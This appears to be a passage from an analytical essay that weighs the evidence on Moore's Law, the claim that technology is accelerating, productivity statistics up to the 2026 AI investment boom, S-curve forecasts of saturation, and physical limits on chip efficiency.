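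Chips got cheaper faster than computers did, partly because a computer also needs a screen, a keyboard and a disk drive. Kurzweil's series is the better guide to the cost of making transistors, but it tracks the price of useful computation less well, because some transistors store data in a cache rather than calculate.

### Growth in waves

Tuomi and Kurzweil argued over short stretches of data. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses a longer series, made up of the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel offered each year between 1959 and 2013. Using only the densest chips avoids Tuomi's problem of cheap models lowering the trend.

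The transistor count in their data doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, very close to Moore's two forecasts. But chips were also getting bigger, with their area doubling every 8.3 years. Transistor density therefore grew more slowly, doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. In the later period, density gained 0.36 doublings a year and area gained 0.12, which add up to 0.48 doublings a year in transistor count, or one every 25 months.

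Burg and Ausubel then found that density had grown unevenly within each period. They identified six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They compared descriptions using the same kind of score as Nagy and colleagues, where lower is better. Two exponentials joined together scored −26, two S-curves scored −40, and six S-curves scored −46.

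The pauses may be less fundamental than this suggests. The procedure for finding waves favoured flat stretches, and a flat stretch in one company's products may only be the wait for its next design. Fitting six S-curves also takes 18 parameters, which is a lot for a series with at most one point a year. The evidence that growth was uneven is stronger than the evidence for exactly six waves.

The data still support exponential growth at an irregular rate. Intel's transistor count rose almost 19,000-fold between 1971 and 2000, far more than disputes about dates or cache could account for. But Tuomi's data, Burg and Ausubel's data, and the six long series in which Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant doubling time do not support a single fixed rate. Growth sped up in the long records of computing performance and cost, but slowed down in transistor counts, the quantity Moore's Law describes.

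### Was the 1975 revision a slowdown or a correction?

Much of that slowing came in the 1970s, and Tuomi and Kurzweil disagreed about whether it was real. Tuomi thought that when Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two, he was reporting that progress was slowing. Kurzweil thought Moore was correcting an earlier mistake, in which case the true rate could have been steady.

Moore's own statements support Tuomi. In 1975 Moore forecast that the pace would later change, and in 1979 he still maintained that the count had doubled every year for about 15 years and every two years after that. If he had been correcting a mistake, he would have withdrawn the yearly figure.

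Oddly, the best support for Kurzweil's reading comes from Tuomi, who found that Moore had overstated his latest data point. The memory chip stored 16,384 bits, but Moore's graph placed it at about 32,000 components and his calculations used 64,000. Moore credited clever design with the improvement that other factors didn't explain, so his estimate of 100-fold depended on the total number of components. With 32,000 components, the improvement is only 50-fold.

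Even so, the generosity makes little difference to the doubling time. Starting from one transistor in 1959, these are the rates that different counts for 1975 imply:

| Components assumed for 1975 | Doubling time since 1959 |
|---|---|
| 64,000 | 12 months |
| 32,000 | 13 months |
| 16,384 | 14 months |
| 4,500 (Intel's 8080 processor) | 16 months |

Using a processor instead of a memory chip lowers the estimate of early growth the most, but the early pace is still much faster than a doubling every two years. Burg and Ausubel also found a slowdown, with the doubling time rising from 14 months to 25. The slowdown was therefore real, although starting the series with a single transistor makes early growth look easy, since the first doubling requires adding only one more.

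### Supply, demand and good fortune

Tuomi attributed the four decades of rapid growth to an unusual industry rather than to a law. In his account, supply ran ahead of demand, and new uses kept turning up to absorb the excess.

In the late 1960s, manufacturers could make chips more complex than they knew how to use. Large systems needed hundreds of different chips in small numbers, and designing each one was expensive. Memory chips avoided the problem because one design suited everybody. Microprocessors avoided it because customers did much of the design work themselves by programming them. Calculators, minicomputers, the IBM personal computer and the World Wide Web then each brought in a new wave of buyers.

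Demand did sometimes fall short. In 1983 customers asked for about three times as many chips as Intel had thought it could make, and the whole industry built factories. Actual demand came to roughly a third of what customers had predicted. Prices collapsed, and Intel cut a third of its workforce. It had an advanced one-megabit memory chip ready for production, but left the memory business rather than spend $400 million on factories in a market where nobody was making money.

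This account explains the bursts of growth better than a law of steady doubling can. Tuomi also used it to forecast that the industry's self-propelled growth was about to end, because computing had become large enough to feel the limits of the wider economy. That did not happen nearly as soon as he expected. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after the turn of the century, and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. New kinds of chip helped sustain the decline, as did cloud computing, in which customers rent machines over the internet.

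### The law as a target

Another explanation for the doubling is that companies made Moore's Law true by planning around it. A manufacturer that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has to do the same or lose its customers, so the forecast comes true if every firm believes it.

The market for memory chips in the late 1970s and early 1980s shows how this could work. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government organised five electronics companies into joint research on advanced chips and paid 40 percent of the cost. Those companies then made the next generation of memory, the 64-kilobit chip, by improving their existing 16-kilobit designs. Most American firms tried to get ahead by introducing techniques meant for the generation after the 64-kilobit chip, and ran into delays. The Japanese chips came out almost two years before theirs. Because the cost of making a memory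 chip falls quickly as production grows, the latecomers faced both higher costs and falling prices. By 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world market for this kind of memory.

Before foreign competition, a delay at a few American firms would have delayed the whole generation of chips. Once foreign firms were competing, a company could lose its market by moving too slowly or by attempting too much at once. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled fairly steadily, about every 26 months.

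Tuomi rejected the idea that Moore's Law drove the industry in this way. Intel's exit from memory supports his view, since no target could make a $400 million factory worth building in a collapsed market. He also noticed that the industry's official plan assumed slower progress than Moore's Law. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which experts from many companies wrote together, defined the law as a doubling every 18 months, but its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed a doubling every three years. If firms were aiming at those forecasts, their target was much slower than the rate newspapers quoted.

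The expectation of doubling did not create the trend, though it may have steadied the later pace. Moore recalled that nobody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast, and the name "Moore's Law" reached a general readership only in the late 1970s, after chips had been through their period of fastest growth.

A target also has to be achievable, and very few industries could improve their product by 41 percent a year for decades. The growth in transistor counts is therefore still good evidence that silicon allowed an extraordinary amount of improvement. The regularity of that growth is much weaker evidence for a general law of technological progress, because competitors who watch the same schedule and spend whatever it takes to meet it can produce fairly steady growth even when research advances unevenly. There is no reason to expect the same regularity from a technology whose makers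 have no such schedule, or no customers willing to pay for each new generation.

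## The case that faster chips do not speed up technology as a whole

Chips could have improved exponentially for decades while most other technology advanced at its old pace or slowed down. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, the economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen, and the investor Peter Thiel have defended versions of this view. They accept that computing power grew enormously but doubt that one can infer much from that growth about progress in medicine, transport or energy.

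Their view is hard to test because there is no unit for measuring technology as a whole. *Is technological change accelerating?*, a 2010 thread on the reasoning and artificial intelligence forum LessWrong, began with a mention of Thiel's scepticism, and the participants soon struggled to decide what to measure. The person who started the thread pointed out that a mobile phone is a modest improvement for people with landlines and a much bigger one for people who have never had a phone.

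One participant proposed measuring how much of the world's economic activity depends on technology that is five, 50, 500 or 5,000 years old. He or she then tried the idea on a genetically modified tomato. Farming is more than 5,000 years old, but much of the world has grown tomatoes for only 500. The genetic modification might count as five years old or 50, and the tomato may travel by air with a barcode on it. Nobody could say how much of the tomato to assign to each age.

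Others suggested weighing the world's machines, or counting inventions separately in each field. Someone linked to a chart of world economic output, but it was in current dollars, so some of its upward curve came from inflation. Another commenter thought it was a waste of time to "ask a quantitative question about an extremely fuzzy concept".

Anyone who wants an answer therefore has to choose a stand-in for technology. Sceptics have used changes in daily life, the usefulness of products, the research needed for each advance, and output per hour of work. Each has different faults, so agreement among them would be some evidence that they are right.

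### Daily life before and after 1970

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, compared his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over the same period, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann was born in 1956, and the main advances he listed from his own lifetime were information technology, the birth-control pill and other reproductive technologies. He had also watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it".

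Gordon made the same comparison at book length in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed almost every part of American life, including food, housing, health, travel and work. Later progress was rapid mainly in entertainment, communication and computing. Many of the earlier changes could happen only once, such as cities replacing horses with motor vehicles. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since the first American jets of 1958.

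Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) describes the earlier gains as low-hanging fruit that the United States had already picked. Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal, distinguishes progress in bits from progress in atoms, with computing moving quickly while transport and energy barely move. His investment firm put the complaint into a slogan: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." (This was the length limit on Twitter posts at the time.)

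The early twentieth century also had growth rates similar to Moore's Law. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, an article from ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, reports that the number of registered motor vehicles in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926. That is a doubling every 27 months, only slightly slower than the growth of Intel's transistor counts from 1971 to 2000. Electricity production grew from 2 billion to 69 billion kilowatt-hours between 1902 and 1926, doubling about every five years.

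These figures measure how many people had a technology rather than how good it was, and the car of 1926 was not thousands of times better than the car of 1900. But the spread of a technology matters at least as much for daily life as its performance. ITIF adds that radio went from 10 percent of American households to 68 percent in the decade after 1925, while far fewer than half of homes had a robot by 2019, 17 years after home robots went on sale.

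The weakness of such comparisons is that the writer chooses what to list. One reader who replied to Nordmann had at first agreed with him, but came to disagree after listing what had changed since about 1957, including pacemakers, medical scanners, container shipping, cash machines, satellite navigation and mobile phones. Another noticed that the illustration for Nordmann's article showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer.

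Nordmann was also too gloomy about medicine. He wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by more than two thirds since 1950.

In a thought experiment, Gordon asked whether people would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets. Nearly everyone keeps the plumbing, but that is weak evidence about which period progressed faster, because the choice compares about ten years of progress with a system that cities took generations to build.

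Child mortality is better evidence because nobody chose it for its appeal, but it cannot fall below zero. Suppose deaths fall by 80 percent, from 200 per thousand children to 40. That saves 160 lives per thousand. Another 80 percent drop, from 40 to 8, saves only 32. The second drop might require better medicine than the first, yet it would change fewer families' lives. The benefits of technology can therefore grow more slowly even when technology advances as fast as before, and the same may be true of computers.

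People's impressions are not much help in judging the pace either. ITIF quotes the futurist Alvin Toffler, who in 1970 announced a change bigger than the industrial revolution, just as Gordon's great century was ending.

### Twice the chip, slightly more useful

Paul Waldman, a columnist for The American Prospect, objected to treating growth in the number of transistors as growth in the amount of change. If change doubled every year, 2023 would bring 1,024 times as much of it as 2013, which he found ridiculous. Doubling every two years would give 32 times as much, which is also hard to believe. A person's first smartphone may change how they live, but the next one, with twice the memory and a chip twice as fast, does the same things a little better.

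Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of the chip maker Philips Semiconductors, turned this intuition into a formula in 1999. He proposed that usefulness grows with the logarithm of technology:

U = log T.

Take a computer's memory as T, measured in megabytes, and use logarithms to base 2.

| Memory | Usefulness | Years from start, at a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 128 MB | 7 | 0 |
| 256 MB | 8 | 2 |
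| 512 MB | 9 | 4 |
| 1,024 MB | 10 | 6 |
| 16,384 MB | 14 | 14 |

Each doubling of memory adds one unit of usefulness, however much memory the computer already has. Raising usefulness from 7 to 14 takes seven doublings, or 128 times the memory. However, this counts as a doubling of usefulness only if memory is measured in megabytes. If it is measured in bytes, the starting value is 27, and doubling that would take 27 more doublings of memory. Each doubling of memory adds the same amount of usefulness in either unit, or any other.

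If technology doubles every two years, then T = T₀ × 2^(t/2), and usefulness is log₂ T₀ + t/2. Exponential growth in chips therefore increases usefulness by the same amount every year. In *Classen’s law* (2009), the blogger who wrote Wikipedia's entry on the law gave this as a reason for not believing in a singularity. The blogger reasoned that a singularity would require usefulness to grow exponentially, so technology would have to grow double exponentially, and that this was unlikely when the industry was struggling just to keep Moore's Law going.

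Kurzweil maintained in 2001 that computing was growing double exponentially. Applying Claasen's law to his formula means taking the logarithm of computing power per $1,000, which rises each year by an amount that itself grows 1.2 percent a year and doubles in 57 years. So even if Kurzweil's formula and Claasen's law are both right, the improvement people notice in one decade would be only about 13 percent greater than in the decade before.

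Kurzweil conceded part of the point in his 2003 reply to Tuomi, accepting that chess programs' ratings had risen linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Chess programs search through possible continuations, and the number of positions multiplies with each extra move. If looking one turn further ahead takes six times the computation, a computer a million times as fast can search fewer than eight turns further.

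But the chess example is less damaging to him than it seems, because the rating scale is logarithmic. On the standard Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead a hundred times as much. A program that gains 50 points a year would outscore its original version ten to one after eight years and a hundred to one after 16. Its odds of winning rise exponentially even though its rating rises in a straight line. Neither scale is the true measure of skill, and most people who play chess on a computer would not care about the difference between the earlier and later versions.

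Claasen offered his law as a rule of thumb, and it fits some products much better than others. A computer with a tenth of the speed needed for video is useless for that purpose, but one that is just fast enough gains a whole new use. Waldman credited the smartphone to a creative leap, but a pocket-sized one could not have been built with the chips of 1980. Cheap chips also go into many more objects, so their total usefulness can grow quickly even when each improvement to a given device adds little.

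The benefit of a more capable chip often depends on other kinds of knowledge. Nordmann gave the example of the "lab on a chip", which takes many more measurements from a drop of blood. He argued that doctors already had more physiological data than they could use, and that the new measurements would not help much until biologists understood disease better.

### More researchers for every doubling

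The logarithm describes what people get out of better chips. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured what goes into making them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as

yearly growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is spending on research and development divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so a general rise in those wages does not count as extra research.

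"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year, the continuously compounded rate for a two-year doubling, but that sustaining this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its old level. To illustrate with made-up headcounts, if 1,000 researchers once produced the 35 percent growth, every hundred of them contributed 3.5 percentage points. If 18,000 researchers produce the same growth, every hundred contribute about 0.2 percentage points.

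An 18-fold increase in researchers over the roughly 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014 means that each doubling took only about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. Bloom and colleagues measure this difficulty with an exponent β, where the number of researchers must grow in proportion to A^β to keep a technology A growing at a constant rate. They put β at about 0.2 for chips and estimate it at 3.1 for productivity in the American economy as a whole, where each doubling would take between eight and nine times as many researchers as the last.

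The comparison of exponents is perhaps the best single argument for treating chips as an exception. Chip research became harder quite slowly, and the industry could afford to hire enough researchers to compensate. Hiring more researchers works far less well elsewhere. Since the 1930s the effective number of American researchers has risen 23-fold, while growth in the economy's productivity has roughly halved. Bloom's group also found falling research productivity in crop yields and in medicine, including drug discovery. Nintil, a blog that reviews research on science and progress, cites a 2020 follow-up by the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that extends the finding beyond the United States.

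The finding depends on measuring progress in percentages. After 20 doublings, the next doubling adds a million times as many transistors as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, research productivity measured in transistors added per researcher has risen more than 50,000-fold. Percentages are still the right choice for a dispute about exponential growth, because the claim being tested is that progress continues at a constant or rising percentage.

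A defender of Kurzweil can answer that he predicted the increase in researchers. In his second feedback loop, success attracts money, which pays for further progress. This describes the chip industry fairly well, since sales of each generation paid for research into the next. But by his equations, 18 times the research effort should have made chips improve many times faster, and it only kept them improving at the pace of Moore's Law.

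The loop also depends on people. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that population might have driven technological growth all along, since more people means more inventors and more room for specialists. If so, progress would appear exponential until birth rates fell, and then stagnate. As the participant admitted, population alone is not enough, since some large countries stood still technologically, as China did from the fifteenth century to the nineteenth. Still, no country can multiply its researchers by 18 every few decades for long unless machines take over much of the research.

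### Output per hour of work

If technology as a whole were speeding up, people should be able to produce more and more with an hour's work. Economists call output per hour labour productivity. They also calculate total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital, so it excludes the gain from giving each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity tracks technology more closely than labour productivity does, although it also reflects better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers to better firms.

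American productivity growth slowed while computing improved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) dates the slowdown from the early 1970s to 1995. Intel's first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, and Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell fastest from 1985 to 1995, so the slowdown covered most of the period in which computers spread through offices. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

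Growth picked up after 1995, then fell away again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these yearly averages for private business outside farming:

| Period | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

In Gordon's longer series, total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, faster than in any row of the table. Output per hour still doubles in about 32 years if it grows at 2.2 percent a year, but by the stricter meaning of acceleration, the American economy has not accelerated in a century.

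Part of the explanation is that computers are a small share of the economy. If they make up 2 percent of output, and the productivity of making them grows by 41 percent a year, they add about 0.8 percentage points to overall growth. That is a large contribution from such a small industry, but slow progress in the other 98 percent can easily hide it.

One reply is that output statistics miss much of what computers do for people. They value most goods at what buyers pay, so a free map or encyclopedia hardly registers. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access.

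Those unmeasured benefits are real, but they would have to be very large to show that technology is accelerating. Labour productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly in 2007–2019 than in the seven years before. Over 12 years that adds up to a shortfall of about 15 percent in output per hour, and unmeasured benefits would have had to grow by that much just to cancel the slowdown. They would also have to be new, because statisticians missed earlier benefits too. When antibiotics saved a child's life, for example, statisticians counted only the price of the pills.

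The other reply is that the productivity gains take time to appear. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), says that when many industries can use a technology, its capabilities usually improve and its costs fall first, then firms invest and adopt it, and measured productivity rises only after that. Firms that adopt such a technology spend years retraining staff and reorganising work. The statistics include the hours spent on this but mostly leave out the know-how firms build up, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

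A delay between faster chips and their economic effects explains fairly well why productivity growth rose in 1995, a quarter of a century after the microprocessor, but it explains the later slowdown less well. By Kurzweil's own figures, computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months from 2005 to 2023, yet productivity growth fell by nearly half during the first part of that period.

### The AI boom in the accounts

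Spending on artificial intelligence has made the question urgent again. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year by late 2026, or 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would exceed the American railway, electrification and telecommunications booms relative to the size of the economy.

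So far this investment has raised American output very little. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that it had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Spending on data centres and equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but he assumed that three quarters of the extra went on imports, which add to other countries' output. His estimate covers only the effect of more spending and leaves out any productivity gain from AI. He called the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large".

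His figures on other investment fit Thiel's distinction between bits and atoms. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on new factories fell by 22 percent in a year, after adjusting for construction costs.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the rising part of the J-curve. A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour productivity growth in private business at 2.2 percent for 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024. Its more recent *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth rates of 2.2 and 2.1 percent are clearly better than the 2007–2019 average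 but ordinary by the standards of the 1990s.

It is also unclear whether AI caused the improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, found that most of the pickup in productivity came before generative AI had spread, and that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The researchers still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

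The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how hard firms are working their existing staff and machines. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent. The series is volatile, so one year proves little, but the gap makes the 2.5 percent figure a weak basis for claiming that technology is accelerating.

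### Long plateaus and rare jumps

These productivity figures all cover about a century, which the economist Robin Hanson thinks is too short. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. Growth was roughly exponential for very long periods, and then the rate jumped.

Hanson's 2008 essay *Economics of the Singularity* estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. It doubled about every 900 years after the invention of farming, and has doubled about every 15 years since the industrial revolution. The first jump made growth more than 250 times as fast, and the second made it 60 times as fast. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause would be machines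 able to do most human work.

Nordmann attributed the sharp bend around 1750 in charts of this kind to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and denied that economic growth on that scale could be equated with technological progress. This objection need not undermine Hanson's pattern, which concerns the growth rate and does not require that technology alone caused it. The thin evidence is a bigger problem. Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and the early figures rest largely on guesses about population because there are no economic records from the Stone Age.

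If Hanson is right, Kurzweil's smooth acceleration is wrong, because growth rates stayed nearly flat for thousands of years at a time. The sceptics' flat productivity figures would also be much weaker evidence about future growth, since a farmer in 1700 could have pointed to an even longer run of steady growth. Moore's Law has so far operated entirely within the industrial period and did not visibly raise the economy's growth rate. Economists would have measured a steady rate up to 2026 whether or not another jump was close.

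## What would count as Moore's Law levelling off

Moore never expected the doubling to last for ever. *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* quotes his warning in April 2005, forty years after his first forecast, that with exponentials "you push them out and eventually disaster happens". One of his own extrapolations had already failed. In 1975 he noted that wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips cut from them, and he expected this to continue. On that trend, wafers would have been 57 inches across by 2000, but the largest Moore could point to a few years later measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

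In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees about single technologies, but he and Modis disagree about how high each curve's ceiling is and what happens when a technology reaches it.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

The standard S-curve, the logistic, assumes that growth depends both on how much there is already and on how much room is left:

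dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M).

X is the quantity, M is its ceiling, and a is the growth rate at the start. The solution, which Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses for his forecasts, is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the moment when X reaches half its ceiling. While X is small, the term in brackets in the first equation is close to one and growth is practically exponential.

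Suppose a chip starts with one million transistors, the count doubles every two years at first, and the ceiling is one billion. The counts below are in millions.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic as share of ceiling | Exponential ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 15.7 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 12 | 64 | 60.2 | 6% | 6% |
| 14 | 128 | 113 | 11% | 13% |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 20% | 26% |
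| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% | 102% |
| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% | 410% |

The exponential and logistic curves stay within 7 percent of each other for 12 years. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 percent, which appears when the logistic reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. But with a doubling every two years, 15 percent is only about five months of progress. Delays and uncertain component counts can easily hide a gap that small. Intel's Itanium was four years late, and estimates of the number of components on Moore's 1975 memory chip differed fourfold.

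The growth rate is not much more useful. It is proportional to the room left below the ceiling, so at a tenth of the ceiling the doubling time has risen only from 2 years to 2.2. The doubling time reaches 4 years at the midpoint, when only one doubling remains.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed that early measurements, even without noise, contain plenty of information about the growth rate but hardly any about the ceiling. In one of their examples, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then starts to slow. Curves with very different ceilings can therefore be identical until the lowest one starts to slow, and even infinitely many perfect measurements before then would not show which curve is right. Fitting a logistic curve gives a definite ceiling only because the formula assumes how growth will slow.

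They also found that fits to early data are biased towards putting the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the present level. Forecasters have made this kind of mistake with world oil production since the 1950s, repeatedly announcing a peak that did not come. Sandberg and his colleagues suggest usually treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a minimum.

Burg and Ausubel fitted two S-curves to the transistor density of Intel's chips up to 2013, and the second levelled off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre, nearly ten times that level. Burg and Ausubel did expect one or two more bursts of growth, but they based this on a separate extrapolation that they described as speculative.

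Modis's ceilings for Moore's Law have a different weakness, because he based them on Moore's remarks rather than on the data. In 2006 he quoted Moore as saying that the industry would not reach its limits for at least another five generations. Modis treated five doublings, a 32-fold increase, as the most growth that could remain, although Moore had offered it as the least. In 2012 he used a newer remark of Moore's to cut the remaining growth to eightfold. He also constrained his curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s, so the fit cannot be evidence for a ceiling at that time.

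His estimates of the ceiling on world population show how much the choice of data matters. He got 9 billion people from twentieth-century figures and 1.75 trillion from figures going back to the time of Christ.

### When one S-curve follows another

Kurzweil answers that a new S-curve begins when the old one flattens. A series of S-curves can sustain exponential growth. If each technology allows ten times as much as the one before, and a new one takes over every 6.6 years, the total fluctuates around a trend that doubles every two years. The six waves that Burg and Ausubel found in the transistor density of Intel's chips came fairly close to this pattern.

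Modis replies that the series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, until none were left to find. The warning is fair, but the ceiling of the larger curve is as hard to estimate from early data as the ceiling of a small one.

In Modis's model, each step takes longest in the middle of the larger curve, so if product cycles have been getting shorter, the technology is past its midpoint. When cycles last 41 percent as long as the longest one, 80 percent of the growth has already happened. Moravec reported that the time to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to under nine months during the 1980s, which is less than 38 percent of the earlier time. If two years was the longest cycle, Modis's rule would imply that more than 80 percent of the growth in computing had happened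 before 1990. But by Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005.

Kurzweil sees shortening cycles as a sign of acceleration, while Modis sees a sign of exhaustion. Deciding between these views requires looking at the size of each step, because in Modis's model the later steps also get smaller.

Kurzweil's answer is weakest on timing. Moore doubted in 2005 that anything would replace the integrated circuit soon, because more than $100 billion of investment had gone into it and a rival would start from almost nothing. Modis allowed that new S-curves might begin around 2030, after a lull of about 20 years. If silicon levelled off and its successor took 20 years to arrive, Kurzweil could still say that the long trend had resumed, but his dates would be wrong.

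### How much room physics leaves

A ceiling estimated from physics does not depend on fitting a curve. The best-known limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost disorder has to leave the computer as heat. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or about room temperature, this is

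1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Real chips are far from this limit. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) puts the heat from a typical logic operation at 100,000 times the minimum, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. If the energy used per operation keeps halving every 2.7 years, as it has since 2000, it would take 45 years to fall by a factor of 100,000.

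No useful computer of the ordinary kind could reach Landauer's limit. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer would have to stay in equilibrium throughout to do so, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy, and faster ones use more still. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, but they would need very different circuits.

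Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a more practical ceiling. (CMOS is the design that nearly all digital chips use.) They added up the energy of an arithmetic operation in two parts:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

For the first part, they assumed that a reliable transistor needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, and that a simple operation on 4-bit numbers would take between 30 and 3,000 switches. The second part covers charging the wires, which probably uses more energy than switching the transistors. The capacitance of a given length of wire had hardly changed since 2007, and the group allowed for at most a tenfold improvement. They assumed the voltage could fall from today's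 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

They then drew many random values from these ranges. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times as efficient as the H100. The H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, so the comparison assumes that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

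A 200-fold improvement is just under eight doublings. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years from 2023, it would reach the ceiling in about 2044, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2037 to 2050. The date is less uncertain than the ceiling because growth is exponential, so a ceiling ten times higher would add only nine years.

The energy ceiling also limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues' figures put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the hardware became free, the total cost would fall 11-fold. Combined with a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, that would make computation about 2,300 times cheaper. At the 16-month doubling time that Kurzweil reports, price-performance would improve that much in 15 years. After that, chips of this kind could deliver cheaper computation only if electricity got cheaper.

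Transistor density also has a limit, because transistors cannot be smaller than atoms. The H100 uses about 10,000 square nanometres of silicon per transistor, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the narrowest feasible transistor would be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide. Packing squares of that width edge to edge would raise density between 45-fold and 1,600-fold, or five to eleven doublings. This estimate is generous because it leaves no space between transistors, although stacking them in layers would raise density further. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected much less shrinkage, with the spacing between gates falling from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

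Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) see less room to reduce the energy used per operation. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, they write that the best systems are already approaching a floor of about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. They cite Ho and colleagues for this, but Ho's central estimate works out at about 3 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 for a 4-bit one. The table in Katti's paper also includes a digital Intel chip, Loihi 2, that uses about 67 femtojoules per operation, so a floor of 100 femtojoules cannot apply to every kind of operation.

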